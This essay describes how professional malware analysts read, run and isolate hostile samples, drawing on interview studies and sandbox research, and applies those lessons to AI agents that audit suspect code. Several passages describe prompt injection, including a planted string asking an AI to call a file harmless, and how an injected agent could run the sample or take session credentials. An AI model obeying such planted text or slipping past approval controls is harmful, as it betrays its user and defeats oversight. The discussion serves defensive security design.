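# What professional malware analysis implies for AI agents that audit hostile code

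## Reading code, running code and asking an AI to judge it

Malware analysis is the work of finding out what a malicious program does, how it does it and what damage it can cause. Professional analysts study files that steal data, hold a company's records to ransom or take over the computer that opens them, and they have developed working rules for handling code that may attack them. In the past few years developers have begun to give similar work to AI agents, which read a compiled program, a software package or a repository (a project's source code together with its history) and report whether it is safe. The rules were developed for human analysts, and how many of them still apply when a language model reads the code is an open question. The answer depends on what each rule was meant to protect.

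### What reading shows and what running shows

*An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, 2021), an interview study with professional analysts, divides the methods into static and dynamic analysis. Static analysis examines a program without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the program and observes what it does. The file, package or repository being examined is called the sample.

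Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email attachment called invoice.exe, finds it odd and passes it to the security team. The analyst starts by reading the file. She computes its hash, a short fingerprint that every identical copy shares, and looks it up in databases of known malware, but finds no match. She extracts the strings, the stretches of readable text inside the file, and finds a web address that nobody at the company recognises. The header, the block at the front that the operating system uses to load the program, lists far fewer system functions than a program of this size would normally call, and most of the remaining bytes look random.

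Anson's *Malware Analysis*, a set of course slides on incident response, places strings and headers under static analysis and treats decompilation as a deeper stage. A decompiler turns a compiled program into readable, approximate source code, which usually lets an analyst follow the logic line by line. For invoice.exe, it produces little more than a few dozen lines that unpack something. The program's author has used obfuscation, which means rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. The form used here is packing, in which a small wrapper carries the real program in encrypted form and decrypts it only when the program starts.

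So the analyst detonates the file, which means deliberately running it in a sandbox built for suspect samples. A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. Within seconds the wrapper restores the real program, which opens the browser's store of saved passwords, sets itself to start whenever the computer does and tries to reach the web address. Reading the packed file would have revealed almost none of this. As one analyst told Yong Wong and colleagues about such cases, "It's much easier to run it and let it decrypt itself."

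Running a file can also miss harmful behaviour, so a run that shows none is weak evidence that the file is harmless. Suppose invoice.exe first checks the computer's language setting and, unless it finds Portuguese, shows a blank page and exits. Detonation on an English-language test machine would have revealed nothing harmful. An analyst with the unpacked code could have read both the language check and the code that runs when it passes. Malware built to hinder analysis, for example by staying inactive when it detects a sandbox, is called evasive malware. Yong Wong and colleagues describe samples that check the language or time zone and do nothing harmful on computers outside their target.

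The two methods also carry different risks. Reading a sample doesn't execute it, so the main danger is a wrong conclusion. But the tools that open a hostile file can also be attacked. The US standards agency NIST warns in its 2013 guide to handling malware incidents that an antivirus product may contain an exploitable flaw. Anson adds that uploading a sample to an online checking service may expose sensitive data, so looking up its hash is better in delicate cases. Running a sample can infect systems outside the sandbox if the sandbox fails to contain it. If the analyst leaves the network connected, the sample may also harm other people on the internet or reveal to its author that someone is investigating. Analysts interviewed by Yong Wong and colleagues worried about both of these network risks.

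### Three working rules

Professional handling of samples comes down to three rules: keep reading apart from running, run only in isolation, and expect the sample to hide.

Keeping reading separate from running means that looking at a file never starts it, and that it runs only when someone deliberately starts it. NIST makes a similar distinction between examining an infected computer for evidence and executing the malware. It calls examination safer for the infected machine, because the malware does not keep running, but concedes that executing the malware is sometimes much faster. It is easier to run code by accident with a package or repository than with a single program, because installing, building or testing a project generally runs code that its author wrote.

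NIST describes isolating a malware sample by moving it to a separate test system and running it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. The analyst observes the sample from the real computer, which stays clean, and afterwards replaces the infected image with a fresh copy. NIST notes that an infection in one virtual system stays there unless it compromises the software that simulates the machine.

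This literature uses the word "sandbox" in slightly different ways. NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* defines it as something that stops software from accessing any system resource it is not authorised to use. Yong Wong and colleagues use the word for tools that execute malware safely and monitor it. A sandbox that contains malware well may still record very little of its behaviour.

NIST warns in a footnote that some malware can detect that it is running in a virtual environment and behave differently. In the same guide, NIST also advises investigators to bring their own verified tools when they examine an infected computer, because the malware may have altered the computer's security software so that it no longer reports anything. The general lesson is to distrust any tool that the sample can detect or influence. For a human analyst that means software, but for an AI agent it also includes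 the model that reads the code.

### How a security-review agent works

A large language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that can interpret and generate both prose and code. On its own, it takes in a prompt and returns a response. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, defines an agent as a model placed in a loop, where it observes the current state, chooses an action, and reasons over the result before choosing the next. A security-review agent has tools, such as file access and a command line, and its task is to judge whether code is safe.

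*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. An ordinary program, the harness, combines the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

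The model's first request might be to list the strings in invoice.exe. The harness runs that command and adds the strings to the prompt. It does the same for a request to decompile the file, and perhaps one to run it, before the model writes a verdict. The model only produces text, and the harness carries out every action on the computer, so the harness is the natural place for a control. Bolin also points out that each new prompt contains all of the previous one, so text extracted from the sample at the first step is normally still there when the model writes its verdict. In long sessions, however, the harness may replace older material with a summary.

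Somebody or something has to decide which requested commands may run. There are three usual arrangements:

- A person approves each command. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for the company's coding agent Claude Code, calls this Manual mode; the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.
- A fixed rule decides. Users of Claude Code can list commands to allow or deny in advance, and a deny rule holds in every mode.
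- An approval classifier, a model that decides in place of a person, reviews the proposed command.

The classifier is now common. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from August 14, 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In OpenAI's Codex, a person is still the default reviewer, but users can hand eligible requests to a reviewer agent.

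Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer should be separate from the main agent. Because training has optimised the main agent to complete the user's task, it is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a given action should go ahead. They add that the reviewer does not guarantee security.

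Approval determines whether a command runs, and the sandbox limits what the command can touch. The two correspond roughly to the analysts' first two rules, and a user can set one without the other. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a default in which Codex has no network access and can usually touch only the current workspace. Most commands inside that boundary need no approval, and the reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe checks only requests to go beyond it. A review agent with these settings could therefore run a suspect file in its own workspace without anyone having decided that it should. The sandbox limits damage, but it isn't designed for detonating malware, and the workspace may well contain the user's own project. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the built-in command-line tool, and that tools from outside providers must enforce their own limits.

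### Text that acts as an instruction

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) calls it "machines social engineering other machines", a comparison to the tricks that get people to hand over passwords. Anthropic describes such attacks as attempts to make the agent deviate from what its user asked for.

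Suppose the strings in invoice.exe include a request that any AI examining the file report it as harmless. A human analyst who finds the request can treat it as evidence that the file is malicious, since a legitimate invoice wouldn't contain one. A model may draw the same conclusion, but it receives the request the same way it receives its legitimate instructions, as text in a prompt. Codex labels many items in the prompt by role to indicate how much weight each should carry, with system and developer messages ranking above the user's. These labels are guidance the model has learned to follow, so they are a weaker barrier than isolation between two computers.

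Reading a sample can be dangerous for an agent with a command line, because a successful prompt injection may lead it to run the sample or do something else its user never wanted. Human analysts take for granted that only running the sample is dangerous. For the agent, keeping reading separate from running depends partly on the judgement of the model, which the sample's text is meant to influence.

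### Where the analyst sits and where the agent sits

During a detonation, the sample runs in a virtual machine while the human analyst watches from the clean computer hosting it. The verdict goes into a report that the sample cannot alter. If the sample damages the virtual machine, the analyst loses only a disposable copy.

An agent may read a file, run commands and judge the file in a single process. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account from April 2026, describes a hosted service that began this way. The session record, the harness and the sandbox shared one container, a lightweight isolated environment for running software. Code that the model generated ran alongside the session's credentials, so an attacker could have obtained them by using a prompt injection to make the model read its own environment. The attacker could then have used the credentials to start new,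 unrestricted sessions.

The harness does not have to run in the same container as the code the agent executes. Anthropic moved the harness and the session record out of the container and put the credentials where code in the sandbox cannot reach them. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends a similar split, with the harness, its approvals and its audit logs on trusted infrastructure while commands run elsewhere. OpenAI accepts running everything together as convenient for prototypes, but warns that this puts control and execution inside the same boundary.

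Moving the harness out gives the agent much of the protection a human analyst has, since the sample can no longer easily reach the credentials or rewrite the logs. It protects the verdict less, because the model still has to read the sample's text and output to judge them, and the same model usually chooses the next command. Nie and colleagues conclude from their review that the field has built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

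### What different kinds of evidence can show

Very different kinds of evidence bear on how well the analysts' rules fit such agents. Interviews are the best source for what professionals do, or at least what they say they do. Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed 21 people, and caution that interviewees may forget steps or be unable to discuss their employers' methods. Studies of analysis sandboxes can measure how much behaviour a run misses, but only for the samples the researchers chose.

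Performance tests measure how often an agent reaches the right answer. Nie and colleagues point out that a correct answer does not show whether the agent stayed within scope or respected its permissions. Reports of malware containing text written for AI readers show that somebody has tried this, but not that it works. A vulnerability disclosure shows that a particular version of a product could fail in a particular way, but doesn't measure how often that happens.

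Escape tests measure what a model can do under conditions that the testers set. Incidents show what happened in actual use, but their records are usually less complete. Experiments with safeguards allow the cleanest comparisons, because researchers can repeat the same attacks with and without the safeguard. However, the company that sells the safeguard has often run or paid for the experiment, and real attackers adapt. Training experiments can show whether a model has learned a careful habit, but it is much harder to establish whether the habit holds against a sample unlike anything in the training data.

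## What interviews show about how malware analysts work

Researchers have observed, interviewed and surveyed malware analysts, and the results fit some of the three working rules better than others. Analysts differ on whether to read a sample before running it, but they agree much more closely on where it may run.

### Reverse engineers usually read first

*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) studied 16 people who work out what a program does without having its source code. All had at least three years' experience. Five analysed malware, and the rest looked for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Each participant chose a program they had recently worked on and repeated the analysis with the same tools, almost always on a shared screen, while the interviewer asked about each decision. The sessions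 lasted 70 minutes on average, although the original work had taken from several hours to weeks.

The researchers found three phases. In the overview, participants tried to get a broad idea of the program, and 15 of the 16 began by listing its strings and the system functions it calls. In sub-component scanning, they skimmed the parts that seemed promising, looking for patterns they recognised. One malware analyst saw a list of well-known websites, followed by code that tried to connect to each of them, and concluded, without needing to read every line, that the malware was checking whether it had an internet connection.

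Participants began focused experimentation once they had a specific question, such as what value a variable holds at a certain point. Thirteen of the 16 answered such questions by running the program, usually in a debugger, a tool that can pause a running program and show its memory. They then returned to scanning with the answer and repeated the two phases until they had what they needed.

Votipka and colleagues conclude that reverse engineers begin with static methods (reading the code) and finish with dynamic ones (running it). The participants had practical reasons for this, and weren't following the rule of keeping reading apart from running. One switched to running the program because it was too complex to trace by eye, and a record of the run would show at once which parts were reached. Another kept reading because his program came from a cheap camera, and setting up a simulated one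 would have taken a long time. Eleven of the 16 programs weren't malware, so running them early would have put little at risk. Seven participants ran the program during the overview, just to see how it behaved.

### Malware analysts often run the sample early

Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed only malware analysts, 21 of them at 18 companies, in hour-long video calls in May and June 2020. They sorted the analysts into three tiers according to the evidence each one extracts from a sample:

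- Tier 1, with one analyst, collects hashes, internet addresses and domain names, which are easy to extract and are used to block malware that someone has seen before.
- Tier 2, with 12 analysts, identifies what the sample does to a computer and over the network, in order to detect related samples or report on what the malware can do.
- Tier 3, with seven analysts, works out the attackers' methods and intentions by comparing malware from several attacks.

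The researchers could not classify the remaining analyst, who had described only part of his work. They also identified five common workflows, which cover 19 of the 21 analysts.

| Tier | Analysts | Usual order of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Extract strings from programs, but run suspicious documents | Addresses and hashes to block |
| 2 | 8 (including the analyst without a tier) | Extract strings, run the sample, read the code if the run shows too little | Signatures that recognise behaviour |
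| 2 | 3 | Extract strings, read the code, occasionally run the sample | Report on the sample |
| 3 | 3 | Run the sample, then read the code to find what triggers its later stages | Account of the attackers' methods |
| 3 | 4 | Extract strings, run the sample, read the code, then imitate its communication with the attackers' servers | Account of how those methods change |

In three of these workflows, which cover 15 analysts, analysts run the sample before reading its code in depth. One analyst said he always starts by running the sample in a virtual environment to see whether it produces anything. If it doesn't, he runs it on a physical computer, in case it detected the virtual environment. He takes the code apart only if it still produces nothing.

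### Why the order differs

The two studies' findings are closer than their summaries suggest. Both treat extracting strings as static analysis, so a reverse engineer's overview and a malware analyst's first few minutes can be almost identical. The work differs mainly in what happens next, partly because of the analyst's workload. Most of the analysts that Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed handled five to 20 samples a week, which leaves little time to read each one closely.

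Obfuscation also affects whether analysts run a sample. Four preferred to run a heavily obfuscated sample to expose its code, while two skipped the run when they already knew the obfuscation technique. Analysts rely more on the code when a client wants to know everything the malware can do, such as recording keystrokes or taking screenshots, because a run shows only what the malware did that time.

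In the Japanese study *Clarification of malware dynamic analysis work* (2022), Yamagishi, Fujii and Sato gave 11 analysts from four organisations the same sample of Formbook, a program that steals information. The analysts worked as they normally would, recorded their screens and wrote a report. An interviewer then went through each analyst's recording with them and asked why they had done each task, when they considered it finished and what had made it difficult.

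All 11 started by looking the sample up on sites that collect antivirus verdicts, and most also consulted reports from online sandboxes that had already run it. Then they prepared an environment, ran the sample and studied the logs. Only two, both experienced, went on to static analysis of the code. The researchers had asked for a dynamic analysis, so this is weak evidence of how often analysts in general use static analysis. They also warn that the required report probably pushed people towards the lookup sites, because it included details found there, such as the names antivirus products give the sample.

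Together, the studies do not support "read first" as a shared professional rule. Analysts treat running the code as a deliberate step, separate from reading it, but many take that step early. A control that stopped an AI agent from running anything until it had read all the code would be stricter than what most of these analysts do. It might still be sensible for reasons specific to agents.

### Where a sample may run

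A better candidate for the shared rule is that a sample never runs outside an environment prepared for it. All 21 analysts in the study by Yong Wong and colleagues used virtual environments, and all 11 in the Japanese study prepared an environment before running the sample. The researchers in the earlier study describe six decisions that go into the preparation:

- Whether to use a virtual or a physical machine. Four of the 21 repeat the run on a physical machine if the sample doesn't behave as expected in a virtual one.
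- Which platform to use. Nine build their own environment, generally from virtual machines. Commercial sandboxes are easier to use but hard to adjust, and open-source ones take a lot of work to set up.
- What the machine should look like to the sample. Ten described a general set-up that suits many samples, while five adapt it to a particular sample, for example by changing the language or adding files worth stealing.
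- What the sample can reach over the network. Seventeen see value in letting it connect to the real internet, with precautions such as blocking traffic of the kind used to overwhelm other people's servers. An analyst who doesn't want to alert the attacker can send it simulated replies instead.
- How long to let it run. Fifteen stop within five minutes, four tend to allow several hours, and three follow malware for months.
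- How to deal with evasion. Sixteen use methods such as stepping past the sample's checks in a debugger or removing them from the program.

Much of this preparation has little to do with safety. According to the study, analysts prefer virtual machines mainly because physical ones cost more and can't handle many samples. They install office software and invent a browsing history because malware may do nothing on a machine that looks unused. Safety comes up mostly in relation to the network, though one analyst added that a short run limits the damage a sample can do. An environment that is well prepared for observing malware can therefore still be bad at containing it.

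The interviews also can't show that analysts never run samples outside an isolated environment. Yong Wong and colleagues asked which kind of environment people used, which assumes they used one. Their published questions don't include whether anyone had ever run a sample outside it, and an analyst is unlikely to volunteer that she once opened one on her office laptop. Votipka and colleagues asked how people understand a program, including their decisions, hypotheses, methods and the patterns they recognise, but didn't ask about isolation.

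In *What do malware analysts want from academia?*, Botacin (2024) asked 21 professional analysts 31 questions between January and March 2023. Eighteen said they did most of their analysis on their own computers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the rule, because the other options were public web services and sandboxes provided by the employer, so "my own computer" would also cover a virtual machine on a laptop. Most of them probably meant that, since so many analysts in the earlier interviews had built their own virtual machines. Even so, each analyst is then responsible for setting up the isolation correctly, on a machine that may also hold her other work.

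The rule describes what the 32 analysts in the two interview studies said or showed they did. The claim that it has no exceptions is an inference, and the samples are too small to show how common exceptions might be. The participants also weren't chosen at random. Botacin recruited through team leaders and former collaborators, and the 11 Japanese analysts all belonged to the same project.

Confidentiality also limited what these studies could observe. Three of the reverse engineers demonstrated their methods on practice puzzles because their real work was secret. In the Japanese study, analysts could stop recording to protect their organisation's know-how. The studies could therefore easily have missed unusually strict or lax precautions at some companies.

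### What worries analysts about their own environments

Yamagishi and colleagues come closest to asking whether analysts trust their isolation. Three of the 11, one beginner and two experienced analysts, said it was difficult to guarantee that the environment was safe. The concern was greatest with custom-built environments, as opposed to open-source or commercial products. Analysts described taking great care over three things:

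- that the malware was not recording their keystrokes and sending them out;
- that the machine had really returned to a clean state after the analysis;
- that outside connections were off whenever they linked the environment to the organisation's own network to transfer a sample.

The analysts were still afraid they had overlooked something, and found the checking a burden. The researchers recommend developing tools to help keep analysis environments safe without disturbing the analysis. Software is promising here because the analysts could already name what needed checking. For example, a program can test whether a connection is closed before every transfer, even when a tired analyst might forget to.

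Nine of the 11 analysts ran Formbook with administrator rights, which let a program change almost anything on its machine. This makes sense if the aim is to see everything the malware can do, but safety then depends almost entirely on isolating that machine from everything else.

### Rules analysts can state

Several of the habits in these studies can be stated precisely enough for software to copy them directly. Four of the 21 analysts in Botacin's survey said their employers did not allow them to use public sandboxes, which typically share uploaded samples with other researchers. An incident responder told Yong Wong and colleagues that his team avoids letting malware make outbound connections during an investigation. Another analyst always takes a snapshot of the machine before running the malware and restores it afterwards. A harness could enforce each of these practices without analyzing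 the sample.

Written procedures are harder to find. Yong Wong and colleagues asked their interviewees whether they followed a documented procedure, but their paper does not report the answers. One of the four Japanese organisations shared a list of required steps, which centred on log analysis. Analysts had to trace which processes the sample had started, then search the logs for particular processes and events. Two of the 11 analysts complained that their shared instructions were partly out of date.

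A rule that is easy to state can also work badly. All 11 Japanese analysts used elapsed time as a reason to end a run, and several explained that some questions will never be answered however long one waits. But the Formbook sample asked for permission to make changes to the computer only after about 15 minutes, and behaved suspiciously once the user agreed. Most of the analysts in the earlier study kept to a five-minute limit, which would have missed this behavior, and automating the limit would have repeated the mistake more consistently.

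### Judgement they find hard to explain

Knowing when to distrust a quiet run is much harder to write down. Four of the five experienced analysts in the Japanese study said it was difficult to tell whether a sample had run successfully. None of the six beginners, who had less than two years of malware analysis experience, mentioned this problem. It seems more likely that they hadn't yet learned to doubt a run that appeared normal than that they found it easy to tell.

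Experienced analysts also had a clearer idea of what they were looking for. On average, they named 17 conditions for finishing a task, while beginners named about eight. Both groups collected concrete details such as file locations, but only the experienced analysts also set out to learn how the malware avoids detection, what it steals and who might be behind it. The difference in the number of conditions was statistically significant, but the exact averages are unreliable because only 11 people took part.

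Analysts also decide informally whether to run a sample again. Only five of the 21 analysts Botacin surveyed always did several runs, and only three always used several sandboxes. The others decided case by case, relying on what Botacin describes as a "feeling" that the sample needed more attention. The third working rule, to expect the sample to hide, is therefore a weaker habit than it sounds. Nearly all the analysts used more than one sandbox at least sometimes, so they knew that behaviour can vary, but few had a fixed procedure for checking.

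None of the 21 analysts ran a fully automated analysis, and about half described their work as mostly manual. One said, "I like automation, but I don't trust it. I recheck everything." He explained that sandboxes never cover everything, because attackers keep changing their techniques. Nineteen expected AI to help with some tasks but thought most cases would still need human analysts. They said this in early 2023, when AI agents could do much less than they can now, so it is better evidence of how analysts see their own work than of what agents can do.

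This judgement is hard to copy partly because people seldom learn it from a textbook. Nineteen of Botacin's 21 respondents had learned malware analysis on the job or taught themselves. One of them said, "You need to think about maliciousness. Nobody teaches you it". In the Japanese study, two experienced analysts said they struggled to train newcomers because nobody had put enough of the intuition into words. All six beginners were unsure which steps to take. The same researchers wrote about training analysts in a second interview-based article, *Cultivating skilled malware analysts* (Yamagishi, Fujii and Sato, 2025).

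Experts also rely on judgement when they decide what to leave unread. In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) measured this instead of asking people to describe it. They had 39 novices and 33 experts analyse two unfamiliar programs on a website that imitated a professional code-reading tool. The site blurred everything except the short block of instructions under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could see how long each person spent on each block. They recorded 272 hours of work.

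The experts visited fewer blocks than the novices and dismissed an average of 22% of them in under two seconds. Novices tended to return to the same blocks several times. The blurring may have distorted the figures, because it prevented people from glancing across the whole screen. But the overall pattern matches what reverse engineers told Votipka and colleagues. One malware analyst in that study avoids any function that the program refers to a hundred times, assuming it is probably routine code added by the compiler.

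Skipping saves a lot of time, but it depends on the program being built in a familiar way, and malware writers have good reason to make the harmful part look routine. Mantovani and colleagues chose programs with common functions and no obfuscation, so their results can't show how often a two-second glance would miss something malicious.

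## How analysts isolate running malware, and what sandboxes miss

The analysts in the interview studies all prepared an environment before running a sample, but much of that preparation was meant to make the sample act, not to contain it. These two goals often conflict. For example, a sample may not act without a live internet connection, but that connection also lets it attack other people's computers.

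### Layers of isolation

Official guidance on isolation is brief. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has referred readers of its malware reports to NIST's 2013 guide, which covers the isolated test system in about a paragraph and leaves detailed instructions to books and websites. Analysts learn the rest through practice. They layer their precautions so that one can fail without the malware getting out.

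Before the analyst detonates invoice.exe, she needs a machine, physical or virtual, that she uses for nothing else. A virtual machine runs on a real computer, the host, using software called a hypervisor. A flaw in the hypervisor could let the malware reach the host, so careful analysts install the hypervisor's security updates promptly and keep their email and other work off the host. NIST discusses a similar choice for office computers, and considers doing risky work in a virtual machine and company work directly on the host "more usable but less secure" than giving each its own virtual machine.

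Before the run she takes a snapshot, a saved copy of the machine's exact state, and afterwards she restores it. This removes the infection from the virtual machine. It also keeps the results clean, because files left behind by one sample could otherwise look like the work of the next. A reset can't undo anything that has already left the machine, such as a stolen password or an attack on another computer. Physical machines take longer to set up for each run, as Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues, in *SoK*, point out in their review of 84 research papers that used malware sandboxes. (The title is short for "systematization of knowledge".)

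The machine should hold no real passwords, keys or accounts, so that malware can't steal them. But a password stealer may do very little on a machine without passwords, so analysts often plant fake ones. For their experiments, Alrawi and colleagues filled a sandbox with 280 fake documents and added saved passwords and browser cookies.

Real credentials are easier to overlook in the cloud, where a virtual machine may have permission to use other services on its owner's account. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises that an analysis environment must not expose internal resources or other accounts. It also warns that sandbox accounts can become long-lived and that people may start treating them as production systems. A sandbox that several teams have used for years may well contain a real credential that nobody remembers adding.

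Practice varies most in how much network access the sample gets. The strictest option is no connection. An analyst can also simulate the internet by having another machine in the lab answer the sample's requests, or allow a filtered connection to the real one. Alrawi and colleagues recommend offering as few network services as possible and redirecting the malware's traffic so that it does little harm outside. They ran their samples on a dedicated network for at most two minutes each, partly to limit attacks on other systems. AWS goes further and allows no malicious traffic to leave the virtual network, which would rule out the live connections that most analysts in the 2021 interviews found useful.

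Finally, the analyst has to get the sample into the environment and the results out. A folder shared between the virtual machine and the host is convenient, but malware that can write to it has a route to the host. One-way transfer avoids this. The analyst copies the sample in, closes the channel before the run, and afterwards takes out only the logs and other records. But one-way transfer does not protect an AI agent from prompt injection, because the records still contain text that the sample produced.

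Newcomers can't rely on published research to learn how to run malware safely. In a review by Alrawi and colleagues, 46% of the papers on detecting malware discussed safety or ethics, compared with 35% of those on observing its behaviour and none of those on defeating evasion. The other researchers may have taken precautions without describing them.

### Containment against realism

Alrawi and colleagues write that people want a sandbox to resemble a real computer, isolate the malware, handle many samples and be easy to extend with new monitoring tools. They conclude that no sandbox can do all four. The main choice is how much of the computer to imitate in software.

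| Sandbox | How it works | Resemblance to real hardware | Isolation | Handling many samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated | Software imitates the whole computer, including its processor | Low | Good | Moderate, with some slowdown |
| Virtual | Guest systems share a real processor under a hypervisor | Moderate | Moderate | Good |
| Physical | The sample runs directly on a real computer | High | None on the machine itself | Expensive |

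On a physical machine the malware controls everything, so the analyst can isolate it only by controlling the network. That may be acceptable for a spare computer in a locked-down lab, but none of the studies of malware behaviour in the review used physical machines. The main reason seems to be that the other two kinds are easier to run at scale.

Network isolation conflicts more sharply with observation, because many malicious programs do little until they receive orders from a command-and-control server, a computer that the attackers use to direct infected machines. If the analyst cuts the connection, the sample may wait. NIST warns that disconnecting an infected computer can cause further damage, because some malware contacts another machine at intervals and overwrites the hard drive when it can't get through. That would do no harm in a disposable virtual machine, but the analyst would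 be observing the malware's response to being disconnected.

Opening the connection doesn't always help either, because attackers often take their servers down before anyone analyses the sample. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis*, Hasui, Matsugaya and colleagues (2026) built a system that creates a stand-in control server from the malware's own code. They tested it on Mirai, which takes over devices such as cameras and routers and uses them to flood websites with traffic.

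The system first has a language model read the decompiled program and describe how it communicates with its server, including the format of each message and the command for each type of attack. A model then uses this description to write a server that the malware will accept. The researchers ran this server on a closed network of three virtual machines: one infected with the malware, one hosting the server and one as the target of the attacks.

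The model got all 20 details of the communication right. Of Mirai's ten types of attack, seven ran as they would have under the original server and one started but didn't finish. The other two never appeared because they needed to contact kinds of server that the closed network didn't contain. Isolation hid part of the malware's behaviour even though the stand-in server worked. The researchers knew what was missing because the model had already found all ten commands in the code. If they had relied on the run alone, they could easily have concluded that Mirai had only eight types of attack.

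Mirai's source code has been public since 2016, so the model might have remembered the answers. To check this, the researchers changed the server address, the encryption key and all the command numbers, and the system worked equally well on the altered version. But they tested only one family of malware and their own variant, and they observed each attack for ten seconds.

They had also hoped to keep the code confidential by using models that run locally, but those models made too many mistakes, so they used Anthropic's commercial models. A team investigating a sensitive attack may be unwilling to send the code to an outside company.

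One older way to get dormant malware to act is to write a stand-in server by hand, which takes skill and time for each new variant. Another older method, RIoTMAN, generates replies while the malware runs. Hasui and colleagues report that it got about 79% of 3,024 samples to start attacking or spreading. They argue that their own approach reproduces attacks more completely because it works out the commands first. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it on a collection of samples as large as RIoTMAN's.

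### When the researchers are the target

Isolation only helps if people use it for the right files. In January 2021, Google reported that attackers had been targeting security researchers who look for vulnerabilities for several months. *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the North Korean government. The attackers set up a research blog and several social media profiles, built some credibility by publishing analyses of known flaws, then approached individual researchers and offered to work with them.

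A researcher who agreed to collaborate received a code project that appeared to be part of the joint work. Building the project ran malware on the researcher's computer. In its own warning that April, CISA (2021) said the attackers wanted to steal information, including exploits (working attacks on software flaws) and details of vulnerabilities still unknown to the software's makers.

The researchers failed to keep a stranger's code apart from their own work. Vulnerability researchers generally know how to use a virtual machine, but a project from a friendly colleague doesn't look like a malware sample. A coding agent takes the same risk if it builds a repository to check whether the code works.

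Weidemann also describes researchers who had not built anything but whose computers were infected after they visited the attackers' blog, even though their operating system and browser were up to date. Google could not confirm how this happened.

Weidemann advised anyone worried about the campaign to use separate physical or virtual machines for browsing, contact with other researchers, files from third parties and their own research. This separates activities by how much the person can trust what comes in, and it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. An analyst who isolated only the files she suspected would still have built the project on her main computer.

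### How malware detects an analysis environment

Containment limits what malware can do, but contained malware can still hide its behaviour from analysts. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes three generations of sandbox evasion, each of which led to a new defence.

The earliest evasive malware checked for traces of virtualization, such as device names that mark hardware as virtual. Defenders removed or disguised these traces. Malware authors then turned to timing, because some operations take longer on a simulated or closely monitored machine. Defenders responded with better simulation and physical machines. More recently, malware has checked for signs that somebody uses the computer, which are scarce in a freshly reset sandbox. In one study cited by Sui and colleagues, signs of this kind distinguished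 real computers from sandboxes with about 93% accuracy. Defenders now age their sandboxes artificially by adding such signs.

Known evasion tricks often fail against current sandboxes. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a public collection of 228 evasion checks was run on four major sandboxes, only 17 got past any of them. But malware authors can test against the same collection, so the checks that matter most are probably the ones it doesn't contain.

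In the measurement study, Sui and colleagues looked for a possible fourth generation. Many people now have AI software on their computers, but sandboxes generally don't. The researchers collected 450 traces that this software leaves and looked for them on seven sandboxes and three ordinary computers with AI tools. Twelve of the traces appeared on the ordinary computers but on none of the sandboxes. On a clean test machine, the share of traces present rose from 0.6% to 17.8% as the researchers installed more AI software. The older checks for virtual machines gave almost the same results throughout.

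This shows that malware could use the difference, not that it commonly does. Malware that relied on it would stay inactive on any victim's computer that lacked AI tools, so the method would suit attackers who target particular groups, such as software developers. Planting a few fake traces in a sandbox wouldn't work for long, since the researchers found that simple checks could distinguish them from working software. A convincing sandbox would need real AI tools, kept up to date.

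Malware can also stay quiet for reasons that have nothing to do with sandboxes. The information stealer StealC contains an expiry date, after which it exits without doing anything. An analyst who receives an old copy would see a harmless-looking run on any computer whose clock was right. (AI models that suspect a test raise a related difficulty.)

Defenders can occasionally use malware's evasion against it. Alrawi and colleagues describe a system that puts signs of a sandbox on ordinary computers so that evasive malware shuts itself down.

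### What analysts find hardest

Sandbox evasion has been studied extensively, but few analysts consider it their biggest problem. In *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 expert analysts at 15 companies between November 2022 and January 2023. Most had more than seven years' experience. The researchers also searched for papers proposing ways to counter evasion in Windows programs, narrowed 961 distinct results to 45, and compared what those papers addressed with what the analysts found most challenging.

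| Type of evasion | What it hinders | Analysts who found it hardest | Papers that address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Understanding the code | 9 (37.5%) | 19 (42.2%) |
| Anti-disassembly | Turning the program's bytes into correct instructions | 6 (25%) | 2 (4.4%) |
| Anti-debugging | Pausing the program and stepping through it | 3 (12.5%) | 7 (15.5%) |
| Sandbox evasion | Observing a run | 2 (8.3%) | 19 (42.2%) |

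The answers in the table come from 20 of the 24 analysts, and some papers count under two types. Research and analysts' concerns differ most clearly on sandbox evasion. It gets as much research as obfuscation, but analysts worry about it less because they can open a sample in a debugger or read its code if it does nothing in the sandbox. One said he could "just run out on a real system" and still have many of the same monitoring tools.

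By contrast, the researchers found few papers on anti-disassembly, though they counted only work from highly ranked conferences and may have missed others. Anti-disassembly makes the analyst's tools misread the program, so everything she concludes from the code may be wrong. One analyst said that a general remedy is hard to build. Some analysts had the same trouble with malware written in less common programming languages, even when its author may not have intended to hinder analysis.

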